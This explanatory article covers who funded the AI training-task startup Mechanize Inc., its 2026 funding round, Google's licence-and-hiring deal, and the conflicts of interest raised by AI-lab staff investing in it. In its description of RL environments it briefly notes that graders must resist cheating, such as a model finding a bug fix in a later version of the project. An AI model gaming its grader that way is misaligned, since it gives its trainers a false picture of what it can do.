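# Who funded Mechanize Inc. at its launch, and how the backing was read

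## Who backed Mechanize when it was announced?

Mechanize, Inc. is a San Francisco startup that builds practice tasks for AI models and sells them to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. Three researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced it on 17 April 2025. Their stated aim was "the full automation of the economy", and the last line of their announcement named seven investors. They included Google's chief scientist, a researcher at the AI lab Anthropic, a podcaster and the manager of a crypto hedge fund. The founders did not disclose the total or individual amounts invested. In 2026 the company said it had raised $9.1 million, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*.

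### The founders and what they sell

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its economic effects. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to Fortune's report on the launch, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025). Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize was announced, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for another month or so. Besiroglu became Mechanize's chief executive. In August 2026 he joined Google DeepMind under a deal in which Google hired Mechanize staff. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Business Insider report, described the deal as complete in September.

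Much of the early anger was at the founders for leaving Epoch to start Mechanize. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, a blog post written soon after the launch, collects calmer versions of the complaint. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built evals (tests of what AI models can do) as a public good were now trying to speed AI up. After talking to Besiroglu, Ngo added that Besiroglu did not accept that the founders had ever belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, agreed with Besiroglu, writing that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed to be against acceleration. Whether the founders' move was a betrayal depends largely on what people had thought Epoch was.

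The product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated task setting in which a model acts and receives a grade. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and the grade serves as the reward. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain give a coding example. Someone takes a software project from a point in its history when a bug made some of its automatic checks fail. The model gets an instruction to fix the bug, along with an operating system and the tools to read, edit and run the code. A grading program then reruns the checks, and the attempt scores if they pass. The lab has the model try the task many times, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) to make whatever the successful attempts had in common more likely.

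Good tasks are hard to write. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the lab has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing, so the task has to be near the limit of what the model can do. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. The grader also has to resist cheating, such as a model finding the fix in a later version of the same project. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter.

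Mechanize has told prospective engineers to think of a task as a take-home test for a coding agent, a model that does programming jobs on its own. Besiroglu, quoted by Outsource Accelerator in 2025, compared it to "a very boring video game" in which the player has an engineer's email, Slack, coding tools and web browser. The company does not train models, and it says on its home page that it has no plans for consumer products in the foreseeable future. It began with software engineering. The New York Times profiled the founders in June 2025, and according to the caption in The Star's reprint, *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), they believe they can eventually automate most white-collar jobs.

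The best-known numbers in the announcement come from that larger ambition. Barnett and colleagues called the market potential "absurdly large" and measured it by the wages now paid to all workers, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. These totals are a poor guide to what Mechanize could earn. If machines could do the same work, competition among sellers would probably push its price below a full salary. Much of what employers did pay would go to the firms that run the models, and Mechanize only sells those firms training material. As a pitch to investors, the figures convey the size of the overall opportunity if the whole project works.

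TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on the launch on 19 April 2025. According to Dyos, Besiroglu told the site how people would support themselves if their jobs were automated. He said wages would rise because people would be worth more in complementary roles that AI cannot fill, and that if wages fell, people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The first argument fits partial automation better, since the full automation described in the announcement would leave no such roles. The second offers more to people who already own assets. Besiroglu added that the immediate focus was white-collar work, since manual labour would need robots.

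### The seven launch backers

The announcement lists seven backers without job titles or amounts. Two of them, Dwarkesh Patel and Marcus Abramovitch, have publicly confirmed that they invested. The evidence for the other five is Mechanize's statement and the press reports that repeat it. None appears to have disputed it, and a young company would take a considerable risk by inventing such prominent backers.

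The announcement lists **Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross** as a pair. Friedman is a former chief executive of GitHub, the code-hosting service. Signalbase, a site that tracks startup funding, calls him a "prolific angel", meaning someone who often invests their own money in young companies, usually small sums in return for shares. Gross co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The two had long invested together through a venture fund named after their initials, and it is unclear from the announcement whether they used that fund or their personal money. Neither seems to have explained the investment.

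**Patrick Collison** co-founded the payments company Stripe and was its chief executive in April 2025. Early coverage often singled out Collison and Jeff Dean, as in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. Collison, too, appears to have given no public reason for investing.

**Dwarkesh Patel** hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show with a large following in the AI industry. On the day of the announcement, he released a three-hour conversation with Besiroglu and Erdil, titled *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). He disclosed his investment in Mechanize in the episode description and above the transcript, writing "I'm an angel investor". The disclosure doesn't include the size of his stake or his reason for investing.

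**Jeff Dean** was chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind, and had led Google's AI work for years. He was also an angel investor. Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave*, counted 37 AI startups that he had backed in two years, or about one every three weeks. Mechanize is not among the eleven that Goldman gives as examples, but this tells us very little because the other 26 are unnamed. Mechanize does fit Goldman's description of the companies Dean backs, which are very young and have technical founders, often former researchers. A venture capitalist who had invested alongside Dean told Goldman that it helps a startup to have "an AI visionary on your cap table" (the record of who owns its shares). At that pace of investing, though, Dean's backing doesn't necessarily mean that he gave a company much time or money. He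 has since left Google and founded a company with three other former Google AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in December 2026 in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*.

**Sholto Douglas** was a researcher at Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models. Patel, another backer, has introduced him on the podcast as a friend. Douglas does not appear to have commented publicly on the investment.

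**Marcus Abramovitch** is the least famous of the seven and the only one who confirmed his investment to TechCrunch for its report on the launch. His profile on Manifund, a site for charitable funding, says he is managing partner of AltX, a crypto trading hedge fund, and was previously a professional poker player and a chemistry doctoral student. He also calls himself an effective altruist, a follower of the movement that looks for ways to do the most good.

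### The disappearance of Jeff Dean's name

In late June 2026, the announcement on Mechanize's website listed six backers. The page was still dated 17 April 2025, and its text matched the version thezvi copied at the launch word for word, except that it no longer included Dean's name. The page had no note of a revision, so a reader who took it for the original would get the wrong list of launch backers.

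Dean's name is also missing from the list of backers on the company's home page and in a profile of Mechanize on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. However, the company continued to name him in its job adverts. *Junior Software Engineer* and *Senior Software Engineer* (2026) both end with a list of six backers that includes Dean and leaves out Abramovitch, and another copy of the senior advert still had the same wording online weeks later.

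| Date of the copy | Where the list appears | Jeff Dean | Marcus Abramovitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Launch announcement, in thezvi | Named | Named |
| 15 March 2026 | Profile on Welcome to the Jungle | Missing | Named |
| 21 April 2026 | Job adverts by Mechanize | Named | Missing |
| 23 May 2026 | Home page of Mechanize | Missing | Named |
| 13 June 2026 | Job advert by Mechanize, still online | Named | Missing |
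| 25 June 2026 | Announcement by Barnett and colleagues, on the company's site | Missing | Named |

The March profile is the earliest sign of a change. Mechanize may not have written it, but it lists the six names in the same order as the company's home page did in May, after the same phrase, "backed by investments from". Whoever wrote the profile probably took the line from Mechanize's site. If so, at least one page there lacked Dean's name by mid-March 2026. That page may have been the home page, which has its own list of backers and which the company could have edited months before or after the announcement. The copies show only that the announcement changed at some point in the fourteen months between the launch and 25 June 2026.

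Neither Mechanize nor Dean appears to have explained why the profile omits his name. The omission does not establish that Dean sold his shares or withdrew, and it is no evidence that he never invested. Five weeks after the profile, the company used his name in adverts to attract engineers. Those adverts omit Abramovitch, whom Mechanize continued to credit on its website, so a name can evidently be dropped from one of the company's lists while the person remains a backer. Someone may have asked for the edit, or two people at the company of about twenty may have been working from different drafts.

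## How much money was raised, and what became of it?

The amount the launch backers invested is not public. In April 2026 Mechanize said it had raised $9.1 million in a later round, from other investors, at a valuation of $500 million. That summer Google negotiated a deal, reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, to hire some of the staff and license the technology. The deal went through, but neither company seems to have disclosed the final price or how much of it went to shareholders. The launch backers' returns are therefore unknown, though they have probably done very well, at least on paper.

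### The launch round

*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) omits the amounts, the valuation and the name of any lead investor, the investor who negotiates the terms that the others then accept. A group of angel investors may not have had a lead investor.

Financial databases do not give the amount raised either. Preqin's *Mechanize, Inc*, a profile in a database of private investments, lists an "undisclosed amount" from individual investors, dated 17 April 2025. That is the day of the announcement, so it may not be when the backers agreed to invest or paid.

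The most detailed account of how anyone joined the round comes from a spring 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Manifund was raising money for an animal welfare fund that Marcus Abramovitch would run, and argued in its post that he was good at spotting promising people early. As one example, Manifund said he had "nudged" his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the founders their first investment.

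Abramovitch corrected this in the comments, writing, "I wouldn't say I 'nudged' him. He was doing it." He said he had invested because he expected a good return, and that "it has been" a good investment. He added that the founders had no problem raising money and that his investment had replaced part of another investor's. He said he would have left Mechanize out of the post, but Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen had really wanted to include it.

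Chen took responsibility for any errors. After speaking to Abramovitch again, he gave a narrower version, in which the main nudge had been to persuade Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their plans. That is a smaller role than getting Erdil to start the company, but it could still have mattered a good deal, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell and so would have had no investors in the usual sense.

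Abramovitch did not dispute that he made the first offer. This fits the rest of his account if he offered early and other people then filled the round, so that making room for him meant giving someone else less. In that case Mechanize would have raised about the same amount without him. He had some reason to play down his influence, since he was replying to a commenter who objected to counting Mechanize in his favour. But the post advertised his ability to get new projects going, and his correction weakened that claim. The correction is also the only first-hand description of demand for the round.

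He gave no figure for his gain, but he wrote that he had donated about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months and would have given less without the investment. This doesn't show that he had sold any shares, since people whose shares have risen may feel able to give away more of their other savings.

### The April 2026 round

A year after the launch, Mechanize said in a press release that it had raised $9.1 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a page that tracks company announcements, dates the news to 24 April 2026 and names Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot as investors, none of whom had backed the company at launch.

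A post-money valuation is the value put on the whole company just after an investment, including the new money. The new investors put in $9.1 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million, which gave them about 1.8 per cent of the company. The other 98.2 per cent, worth $490.9 million at the same price, stayed with the founders, the launch backers, the staff and any other existing shareholders. A 1 per cent stake before the round would have become about 0.98 per cent after it. This assumes that the whole $9.1 million bought newly issued shares, as is usual.

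D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora, the question-and-answer website, and joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Chaplot is most likely the AI researcher Devendra Singh Chaplot, who worked at the French AI lab Mistral and then at Thinking Machines Lab.

Mascorro is an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he already knew this market. In March 2026 the firm led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, another maker of RL environments (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*). In *Investing in Deeptune*, Mascorro and Casado (2026) argued that as models start to use tools and to write and run code, progress is now also limited by the supply of good environments for practice and testing, as well as by the data used in a model's first broad training. The argument applies equally well to Mechanize, and it is the closest any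 of the three has come to giving a public reason for backing the company.

Mascorro invested in Mechanize about a month later. Distill Intelligence lists him by name and does not mention Andreessen Horowitz, so he probably invested his own money. Venture firms tend to avoid backing two direct competitors, and a personal investment would have been easier to reconcile with the Deeptune deal.

The sum was small relative to the company's costs. Mechanize's *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, an advert aimed partly at new graduates, offered a base salary of $300,000 plus shares and bonuses, and it put the team at about twenty people. Twenty such salaries come to $6 million a year, so the round would have covered them for about eighteen months. Bonuses would have shortened that, since top performers could earn more in bonuses than in salary, according to the advert. Mechanize probably had substantial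 income from customers, given that it paid this well and sold less than 2 per cent of itself, although it could also have had money left from the launch.

The $500 million figure takes the price that three people accepted for a small share of Mechanize and scales it up to the whole company. It doesn't mean that anyone had offered $500 million for all of it.

### Why the $9.1 million often appears beside the wrong names

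Several sites attribute the 2026 funding to the 2025 backers. Signalbase describes a $9.1 million seed round backed by Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison. The jobs site Rocketlist has a page titled *Mechanize, Inc* that shows "$9M raised" next to six of the launch backers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had raised the $9.1 million from investors including Friedman, Collison and Dwarkesh Patel.

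In May 2026, a month after the new round, Mechanize's home page still credited only launch backers and did not mention Mascorro, D'Angelo or Chaplot. Anyone who looked there for the investors behind the $9.1 million reported in the news would have found the wrong names.

The same mistake could also have come from news reports about Google. 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese version of a Business Insider report, mentions the famous backers in one paragraph and the $9.1 million in the next, without connecting them. SiliconANGLE covered the same Business Insider story on the same day, and its writer may have combined the two facts.

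The valuation is the best reason to treat the $9.1 million round as separate from the launch funding. PYMNTS, citing the press release, reports that the $9.1 million round valued the company at $500 million. It seems unlikely that the launch backers invested at that valuation in April 2025, when Mechanize was newly announced and two of its three founders had not yet left their previous jobs. Abramovitch was also already calling the investment a good one in spring 2026, months before the Google talks became public. That would make little sense if he had invested at a $500 million valuation.

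Some launch backers may have invested again in 2026, since companies often name only a few of the investors in a round. But unless Mechanize or a backer says so, there is no good basis for crediting them with any of the $9.1 million. The error also means that "$9M raised" is probably too low, because Mechanize's total is $9.1 million plus whatever it received at launch.

It would also distort any estimate of the backers' profits. A reader who thought they had invested at a $500 million valuation might compare that with Google's $1.5 billion and conclude they had tripled their money. If they invested at a much lower valuation, their gain could be many times larger.

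### Google's deal

Business Insider reported on 5 August 2026 that Google had been in talks with Mechanize for several weeks. According to Bianews, the report cited four people with knowledge of the talks, who put the value at more than $1.5 billion and said the details could still change. One of them said Google wanted a non-exclusive licence, which would leave Mechanize free to license the same technology to others. Both companies declined to comment.

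This was a talent-and-licence deal, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and pays to use its technology without buying the startup. Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of what it had built, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Such deals appeal to buyers because they provide the people and the technology without the antitrust review that a full acquisition can bring. IT之家 named the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority as the regulators whose review such deals can avoid.

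Google wanted help with coding, where OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had won over many developers. The people it hired were to work on evaluating and developing models. Mechanize had recently demonstrated its ability in that area with GBA Eval, a test released in May 2026 that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch.

Google had made several deals of this kind. In 2025 it paid $2.4 billion in licence fees in a deal that also brought it senior staff from the coding startup Windsurf, PYMNTS noted. In May 2026 it agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Those two prices differ 24-fold, so earlier deals are little help in estimating what Google finally paid for Mechanize.

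The Next Web reported that the company had about 35 employees when the talks became public. At $1.5 billion, that is roughly $43 million per employee, including those who stayed behind.

April's $500 million was a value for all the shares in Mechanize. The $1.5 billion was a proposed price for a licence and some of the staff. Google was not buying the shares, and part of the price may have been pay for the people who moved. The two figures therefore don't show that the company tripled in value in a little over three months.

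The press was slow to learn that the deal had gone ahead. On 25 August, Gonzales (2026), in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*, still described it as something Google might do. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile dates the move to Google DeepMind to August, so the companies may have already settled the deal when the article came out. The deal was not reported as complete until 12 September.

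More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved to Google as well. Most of those who moved were to work on mid-training, a stage between a model's broad initial training and its final tuning. Guive Assadi took over as chief executive of Mechanize, which was expected to continue its other business. IT之家 wrote that the company had lost its founding team, which suggests that Barnett and Erdil also left, but Besiroglu is the only founder it named as joining Google.

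The same article says the financial terms are now public, but the only price it gives is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. The claim may be a mistranslation of a statement that the terms were *not* public. No confirmed final price seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Why the backers' return is unknown

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares, so a backer who knows their percentage can work out roughly what they will get. Here Google could pay in several ways. It could pay a licence fee to Mechanize, which could pass some of it to shareholders or keep it to run the business. Google could also pay the staff it hired, through salaries, bonuses or Google shares, and none of that would go to outside investors.

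To calculate a launch backer's return, one would need to know the valuation at which they invested, which determines how much of the company each dollar bought, and how far later share issues had reduced that percentage. The April 2026 round reduced it by about 1.8 per cent, but Mechanize also gives shares to employees and has not published how many.

The next figures needed are the final price of the Google deal and the share of it that went to shareholders. That share is hard to define even in principle, because the founders and many of the staff are shareholders themselves. An engineer who moved to Google might have been paid both as a new employee and as an owner of Mechanize. Some investors may also have had a contractual right to be paid before others.

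The table shows how much these unknowns matter, using an imaginary backer who invested $100,000 at the launch. **All its numbers are invented** except the 1.8 per cent reduction from the April 2026 round. It ignores shares given to staff, taxes and any special rights.

| Invented valuation at launch | Invented final price | Invented portion paid to shareholders | Backer receives | Multiple of investment |
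|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.5 billion | 50% | $3.7 million | 37 |
| $50 million | $1.5 billion | 50% | $1.5 million | 15 |
| $20 million | $1 billion | 50% | $2.5 million | 25 |
| $20 million | $1.5 billion | 20% | $1.5 million | 15 |
| $50 million | $1 billion | 20% | $0.4 million | 4 |

In the first row, $100,000 buys 0.5 per cent of a $20 million company, and the 2026 round dilutes this stake to 0.491 per cent. Shareholders receive half of $1.5 billion, or $750 million, and 0.491 per cent of that is about $3.7 million. The last row changes all three assumptions, which cuts the result to about a ninth. None of the invented figures is especially far-fetched.

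The multiple does not depend on how much a backer invested. In the first row, someone who put in $1 million on the same terms would also have made 37 times their money, receiving $37 million. So even if the launch valuation became public, readers would still need to know the size of a backer's stake to work out that backer's gain in dollars.

The 2026 investors' returns are easier to estimate because their total investment and the valuation are known. If Google paid exactly $1.5 billion and Mechanize distributed all of it to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the three investors would have received a total of about $27 million, three times what they had invested a few months earlier. If shareholders received only a third of the money, the three would have roughly broken even.

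Both groups may also still own their shares, since Google did not need to buy them. Mechanize kept its technology and could still sell to other labs, but it lost its chief executive and much of its engineering team. The shares' value now depends on how well Assadi can rebuild the company and how much of Google's money stayed in it.

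## Why did it matter that some backers worked at AI labs?

Mechanize sells RL environments to AI labs, so a backer who works at a lab may own part of a company that supplies their employer. Sholto Douglas worked at Anthropic, which was probably Mechanize's main customer. Jeff Dean was still Google's chief scientist when Google began negotiating with Mechanize. There seems to be no public evidence that either man influenced a purchase or passed on confidential information. Lab staff have also backed several of Mechanize's competitors, and few people commented on the practice in Mechanize's case.

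### How an investment could become a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interests could affect their judgement at work, even if they behave well. A lab employee with shares in Mechanize would have one if they helped decide whether the lab bought Mechanize's environments or how much it paid for them.

A small stake could be enough. Suppose a backer owns 0.5 per cent of a company that makes environments, and the backer's lab signs a contract with it worth $2 million a year. The backer's portion of that revenue is only $10,000. But if investors value the company at 20 times its annual revenue, the contract adds $40 million to its value and $200,000 to the backer's stake. These numbers are invented, but a single contract really can matter that much in this market. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote that almost all the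 makers of RL environments were very young companies with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. (This is Dylan Patel, an analyst, and not the podcaster who backed Mechanize.)

A supplier would also benefit from knowing where a lab's unreleased model fails, since good tasks sit near the limit of a model's ability, and an employee could leak that information. But labs also help their suppliers openly. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic gives some new suppliers tips on how to build environments, so a supplier could be well informed without a leak.

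The most certain benefit to Mechanize was the credibility its backers' names gave it, which involves no misconduct. The venture capitalist who told Goldman that Dean's name helps a startup also called it "a sign that somebody in really advanced technology has looked at this". The names may have helped Mechanize more with hiring and sales than with fundraising, which was easy anyway.

Employers usually manage these conflicts by asking staff to declare their investments and keeping them out of the relevant decisions. In its public code of conduct, for example, Google tells employees to consider whether they can influence any business it does with the outside company, how far the company's work overlaps with their own, and how large the investment is relative to their wealth. The code does not ban every investment in a supplier. Showing that a backer had broken a rule like this would require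 knowing the size of the stake, the backer's role in purchasing and what they had told their employer. None of this appears to be public for Douglas or Dean, though Mechanize publicly named both men as backers on the day it launched.

### Douglas and Anthropic

Of all the backers, Douglas had the job most closely related to Mechanize's product. In May 2025, five weeks after the launch, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in his notes for a podcast episode that Douglas "focuses on scaling RL" at Anthropic (Metacast, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, 2025). Scaling RL means training models with far more computing power and tasks, and Mechanize makes the tasks. Douglas was therefore well placed to judge whether the company could succeed, which may be the only reason he invested.

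Anthropic was very likely a customer by spring 2026. In the forum discussion of Manifund's animal welfare fund, Austin Chen wrote that "it seems like Mechanize mostly sells good code RL environments to Anthropic". Chen gave no sales figures and worded this as an impression. But Chen was in touch with Abramovitch, who had invested in the company, and so may have known more than most outsiders. Mechanize says on its home page only that it sells to "the leading AI labs". The plural suggests Anthropic was not its only customer, which fits Chen's "mostly".

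Anthropic's buying habits also make the claim plausible. Kourabi and Patel called it "an aggressive buyer" of RL environments and estimated that it was working with more than a dozen suppliers. It was often a new company's first customer, and coding was still central to its efforts. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This doesn't show what Anthropic eventually spent, but a lab considering spending that much would have had good reason to try a supplier that specialised in software engineering.

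Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wanted many suppliers so that environments would become interchangeable and cheap. Mechanize's shareholders, however, would do better if its tasks were hard to replace and expensive. The company has published an essay called *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. If Douglas had advised Anthropic on how much to pay for good tasks, he would have had a personal stake in the answer. But he presumably also had shares in Anthropic, and if they were worth much more than his stake in Mechanize, he had a stronger reason to want Anthropic to spend its money well.

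It is unclear whether he had any say in purchasing. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic had built a platform for dealing with its suppliers, and they believe it required most environments to run on particular software frameworks. A formal system like that leaves less room for one researcher to favour a company. But somebody has to judge whether the tasks are good, and a lab would naturally ask its RL researchers.

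If Chen was right about the customers, Google's 2026 deal moved engineers from a supplier to Anthropic to Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Douglas, whom Mechanize still listed as a backer in May 2026, may have made money from it. This is an ordinary risk of investing in a supplier, because the investor profits when the supplier gets a good offer, even from a rival of the investor's employer.

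### Dean and Google

Mechanize was one of dozens of investments for Dean, who had been backing young companies since at least 2016, according to Goldman. The amount he put into Mechanize is unknown, but someone who invests that often is unlikely to depend heavily on any one company.

Some of the 37 AI startups Dean had recently backed competed with Google, including Perplexity, whose AI search service challenges Google Search. Goldman found Dean "surprisingly independent" for someone so senior. Since Dean could openly back a competitor to Google's most important product, his backing of a possible supplier would have attracted little attention.

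He also backed Bespoke Labs, another maker of RL environments. That gave him less reason to steer Google towards Mechanize in particular, though he would still have gained if labs spent more on environments.

Kourabi and Patel describe Google DeepMind's purchases of environments as decentralised, driven by researchers on different teams who were particularly interested in coding and computer use. Dean's opinion would have carried weight with those researchers, but he would not necessarily have been involved in their purchases. It is unclear whether Google bought anything from Mechanize before the 2026 deal.

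The deal raises a more serious question because Dean was still at Google for at least part of the several weeks of talks before they became public. If he still owned shares in Mechanize, he stood to gain from a deal that his own employer was negotiating, and that was worth far more than a typical contract for training tasks. There is no published report that Dean took part in the talks. He may no longer have been a shareholder by then, since Mechanize had dropped his name from some of its lists of backers months earlier, without explanation.

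Google announced Dean's departure on 5 August 2026, the same day the talks became public. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) covered his exit that afternoon, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported the talks that evening. The Next Web discussed both as part of a bad week for Google's AI business, but did not suggest that one had caused the other. No other published account appears to link them either.

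Each event has a good explanation on its own. Google needed better coding models, and Dean, after 27 years at the company, wanted to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make choices that weren't purely about financial interest. The split also seems to have been friendly. According to Nolan, Google's parent company Alphabet was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply it with computing power, which it would be unlikely to do if it had pushed Dean out over a conflict of interest.

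### Friedman and Gross at Meta

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta in the summer after the launch. The technology talk show TBPN covered Friedman's confirmation on 3 July 2025, eleven weeks after Mechanize announced its backers. Gross was running Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab, when Mechanize launched, so he moved from one possible Mechanize customer to another.

They invested before they joined Meta, so the investment can't have been a way for Meta employees to get a stake in a supplier. It could still have created a conflict of interest later. Meta trains its own models and had launched a coding agent by August 2026, according to The Next Web. It is not publicly known whether Meta ever bought environments from Mechanize.

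Mechanize's other customers might also have worried about shareholders who worked for a competitor. Scale AI, a supplier of training data with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, lost business over a similar concern. Kourabi and Patel write that after Meta absorbed most of the company, several labs largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were buying. But Meta had taken over much of Scale's business and hired some of its leaders, whereas an angel investor with a small stake normally has no right to see a company's work for its customers. If Chen's account was accurate, having two shareholders at Meta did not stop Anthropic from buying from Mechanize.

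### Lab employees behind other makers of environments

Mechanize was not unusual in having backers from AI labs. At least three other companies that make RL environments have had backers from AI labs or from other companies that buy environments.

Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies, with code, support tickets and emails, in which AI agents practise long tasks. In *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, Dina (2026) reported that the company's angel investors included people working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Dean, and called the list "unusually pointed".

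Lazarus reported that Deeptune's investors in March 2026 included Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, and Brendan Foody, chief executive of the training-data company Mercor. Deeptune said it had built hundreds of environments for leading AI labs. Mercor, also a Deeptune customer, bought the company less than four months after Foody invested. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, quotes Foody as saying that a possible purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation, actually".

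This is the clearest known case of someone using a personal investment in an environment maker to prepare a deal for their employer. The evidence of motive is good because Foody admitted it, whereas Douglas and Dean have said nothing comparable. Google's deal came sixteen months after Dean's investment became public, so there is little reason to think he invested with that deal in mind.

The third company, Plato, pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations where labs train and test agents. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, joined Plato's $16 million funding round in October 2026, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like Dean, he held one of the most senior AI jobs at a large technology company when he invested.

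| Company | When the backing was reported | Backers from labs or other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | April 2025 | Sholto Douglas (Anthropic), Jeff Dean (Google) |
| Deeptune | March 2026 | Noam Brown (OpenAI), Brendan Foody (Mercor) |
| Bespoke Labs | July 2026 | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; Jeff Dean (Google) |
| Plato | October 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft) |

These examples don't show how common the practice is. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, and journalists are more likely to mention famous investors than obscure ones. The reports about the other three also came at least eleven months after Mechanize's launch, so they are weak evidence of what was normal in April 2025. Dean's long record of investing is better evidence that people at the top of AI labs were already investing their own money in AI startups.

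### How people reacted to the lab backers

Few people seem to have discussed the lab employees' investments. The responses thezvi collected after the launch are about the company's goal and the founders' departure from Epoch AI. The criticism Dyos described, from economists and policy experts, was aimed at startups that automate jobs, not at their funders.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, came closest to accusing the labs of funding the replacement of workers. Aguirre criticised Mechanize and large companies in general, without mentioning Mechanize's backers. Aguirre wrote that many of the world's biggest companies were already pursuing the "giant prize" of automating most human labour, and expected this automation to be a huge loss for most people.

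The link to the labs bears on another argument from the launch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk and policy, welcomed Mechanize as a possible push towards specialised AI, which he considered safer than a race to general superintelligence. Richard Ngo replied that it was one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. He also pointed out that lab researchers had often described a shortage of good evals as a bottleneck. Mechanize's later business supports Ngo, because the labs that buy its environments can use them to make their general models better at working independently. Lab employees who backed Mechanize were therefore helping to pay for something their employers needed.

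Chen defended that outcome. Chen acknowledged that people in the effective altruism community disagreed about whether speeding up Anthropic was good, but leaned towards thinking it was, partly because Claude Code was so useful. Chen added that the answer would be the same if Mechanize mostly sold to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This defence of selling to labs would satisfy only someone who already thinks faster progress at the labs is acceptable.

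Hardly anyone seems to have publicly defended the lab employees' investments as ordinary angel investing, probably because so few people had attacked them. Goldman comes closest in an article that presents Dean's investments as a sign of his interests and his independence from Google. Even thezvi, who strongly disagreed with the founders, was no longer worried about the effect of more money going into AI development and cared more about which abilities a company was trying to create.

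To anyone who objects to automating jobs, the backers' work at the labs probably mattered more than their investments. Douglas's job was to improve the training method that Mechanize supplies, and Dean had led Google's AI research for years. Mechanize could probably have replaced either man's money, but not the credibility his name gave it.

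## How were the podcaster's and the effective altruist's investments read?

Dwarkesh Patel's investment drew very little criticism, even though he interviewed two of the founders on the day of the launch. Critics of the interview mostly argued with his guests. Marcus Abramovitch's investment caused a short dispute a year later, when Manifund, the charitable funding site, presented it as one of his achievements. People worried about AI risk also complained about the charitable grants that had paid for the founders' work at Epoch AI.

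### Patel's interview with the founders

Patel disclosed his investment in the written notes to his interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, but he doesn't seem to have mentioned it aloud. In his published transcript, which leaves out the advertisements, he introduces the guests as the former heads of Epoch who are launching a company "dedicated to automating all work", and never mentions his stake. One viewer who had watched the first 45 minutes wrote on an online forum that Patel was on Mechanize's list of investors, but didn't know whether the podcast disclosed his investment.

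Listeners did hear about Patel's other ties to the guests. Erdil had tutored Patel in history for a series of lectures with the historian Sarah Paine. They had also worked together on a blog post about companies run entirely by AI, and at the end the guests thanked Patel for lending them his studio. He evidently knew how they thought before he backed them, which may be largely why he invested. He might also have gone easy on them for the same reason, even if he hadn't invested.

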